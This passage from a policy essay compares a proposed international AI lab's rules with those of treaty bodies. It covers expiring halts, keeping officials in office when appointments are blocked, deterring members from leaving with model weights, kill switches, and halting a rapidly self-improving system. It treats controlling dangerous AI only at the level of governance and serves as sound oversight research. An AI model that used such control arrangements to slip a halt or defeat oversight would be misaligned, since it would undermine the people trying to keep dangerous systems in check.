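The whaling ban has lasted for decades because its opponents need three-quarters of the votes to lift it. Under a sunset clause, a ban expires unless its supporters get enough votes to renew it. Members of a joint AI lab would have to choose whether restrictions continue or expire by default, and several proposals already include time limits.

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the head of the technical body could tighten the limit on training immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Since approval would need both the United States and China, either could restore the old limit by withholding its approval. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a related idea, in which the United States would pause its most advanced AI development for one month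 while governments drafted treaties. If they failed to agree in time, the pause would presumably end anyway.

An expiry date makes a halt easier for reluctant members to accept, but a dangerous model may still be dangerous when the halt expires. The best arrangement may depend on how many members want the halt. In a body of ten, the rules could let any four members stop a system for 30 days and require six votes to keep it off for longer. The four would have time to present their evidence but could not hold up the project indefinitely. A halt that began with six votes could stay in force until seven members voted to restart.

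The record supports paying attention to the default, meaning what happens if no decision is reached, but it offers little help in choosing how long to wait before the default takes effect. The 30 days in the Iran procedure gave diplomats time to negotiate, whereas a lab would need time to investigate a model, so its designers would have to know how long the tests take before they could set a sensible period.

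### Protecting appointments and budgets

The United States disabled WTO appeals by blocking appointments, without changing the rules on rulings. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has the same weakness. Its Executive Council would appoint the head of the technical body and adopt the budget by consensus, so either country could leave the post empty or the inspectors unpaid.

Existing technology projects have similar rules. ITER, an international nuclear fusion project, requires unanimity to elect its director-general and approve its budget, according to Forethought. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board needs only a two-thirds majority for both.

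Lowering the threshold does little good in a project where one state has more than a third of the votes. It would help more to let officials stay in office until members choose their successors, and to continue last year's budget until members agree on a new one. The point of contact who carries out halts in the Hastings-Woodhouse design also needs a deputy, so that halts can still be carried out when the post is vacant.

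Keeping a safety official in office until a successor is appointed would prevent a member from weakening oversight by blocking the appointment. Shutting the lab down whenever a safety post falls vacant would also prevent this, but it would let a member that wanted a shutdown get one by blocking the appointment. Of the lessons from other bodies, keeping the official in office is probably the easiest to apply, and it needs no special assumptions about AI.

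### Planning for members that leave

After Japan left the whaling commission, it hunted whales only in its own waters. A state that left an AI project might do much more damage. It could take its researchers and whatever model weights it could copy, and a single dangerous system built outside the project could affect every member.

Forethought would deter this by having members promise not to train models with more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's approval. Countries that refused to join or cooperate would lose access to AI-related trade. The split weights would make it harder to leave with a finished model, and the kill switches would make it harder to take over a working data centre.

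These measures would restrain a small member better than they would restrain the United States, which would have half of the project's computing power on its territory. The allies would have some leverage, because the United States depends on them for parts of the chip supply chain. It did not depend on them in this way for satellites in the 1960s, so Forethought thinks allies could negotiate better terms for AI than they did then. Their leverage is strongest before the United States has the chips it needs, so they should secure any right to halt in the founding treaty.

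### Where the comparison with other bodies is weakest

Other international bodies mostly work too slowly to be a model for emergencies. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has one of the shortest deadlines, gives its Council 12 hours to stop an inspection. Hastings-Woodhouse does not rule out that an AI system could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or minutes, but considers this speculative. Governments could not vote fast enough to stop that. The staff would need to halt the system first, and governments could then vote on whether to restart it.

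A lab with nine founders would also be much smaller than the WTO or the Montreal Protocol. Small groups can reach agreement more easily, but one change of government could create or remove a blocking minority. If a deployment needs six founders' votes and exactly six support it, any one of them can demand something in return for its vote.

The dominance of one member matters even more. At the IMF, the United States cannot cut an SDR allocation alone, but it could if it held 52 percent of the votes. A low threshold for halting therefore protects the other members only if they can reach it without the largest member, so counting states is more useful here than counting shares.

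Finally, some deployments cannot be undone. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a vote to halt has no effect on those copies. Only the threshold for starting matters for such a release. A rule that makes halting easy is valuable for systems that stay on machines the project controls, but a lab cannot rely on it for every kind of deployment.

### The case against an easy halt

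The most serious practical objection to letting a minority halt a system is that it could use this power for purposes other than safety, as France used its veto over the Libya sanctions to bargain for compensation. Members of an AI lab could demand a larger share of the profits or cheaper access to the models. A high threshold for deployment already lets a minority bargain before a system starts, but a low threshold for halting it would let a minority bargain again at any time, when businesses and governments might depend on the system.

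Forethought wants the project to sell equity to pay for training runs several times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Investors would presumably pay less if four governments could shut down the project's main product. The seabed rules made approval the default partly because their drafters expected mining companies to have the same worry.

Staff could also misuse the power to order a pause. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone might sabotage the project while claiming to be worried about safety, and suggests letting staff only request one. But a request takes time to review, so the report treats immediate authority to pause as the more cautious choice and relies on senior approval for longer pauses to limit abuse.

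There is also a good argument that needless halts are worth their cost. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, L the loss if it runs and is dangerous, and C the cost of a halt if it is safe. If a halt would prevent the whole loss, it is worth ordering when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + L).

If the loss from a missed danger would be 99 times the loss from a needless halt, halting is the better choice once the chance of danger exceeds 1 percent. A rule that requires most members to be convinced of the danger will often delay a halt too long. The calculation supports easy halts for the gravest risks but not for ordinary faults, where the potential loss is much smaller. It also assumes that members give honest estimates, so it does not resolve the concern about bargaining.

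Limiting the grounds for a halt would help prevent misuse. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Council may stop an inspection only for stated reasons, such as abuse of the procedure. A lab could require members to state a safety concern and share the evidence with the other members. A determined government could invent a concern, but would have to defend it before experts, and an expiry date on the halt would limit what the government gained.

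The remaining objection is that members would leave and build alone, or that outside rivals would overtake the project during a pause. Scher and colleagues, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The team argues that an agreement does not need every country, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing can detect and deter outsiders who try to build superintelligence.

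This reply is convincing for most countries, because few could train a leading model without chips from the coalition. It is much weaker if the state that leaves is the United States, which had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Abecassis and colleagues. Its allies could refuse to supply new chips or the machines that make them, but the chips already in American data centres would keep working.
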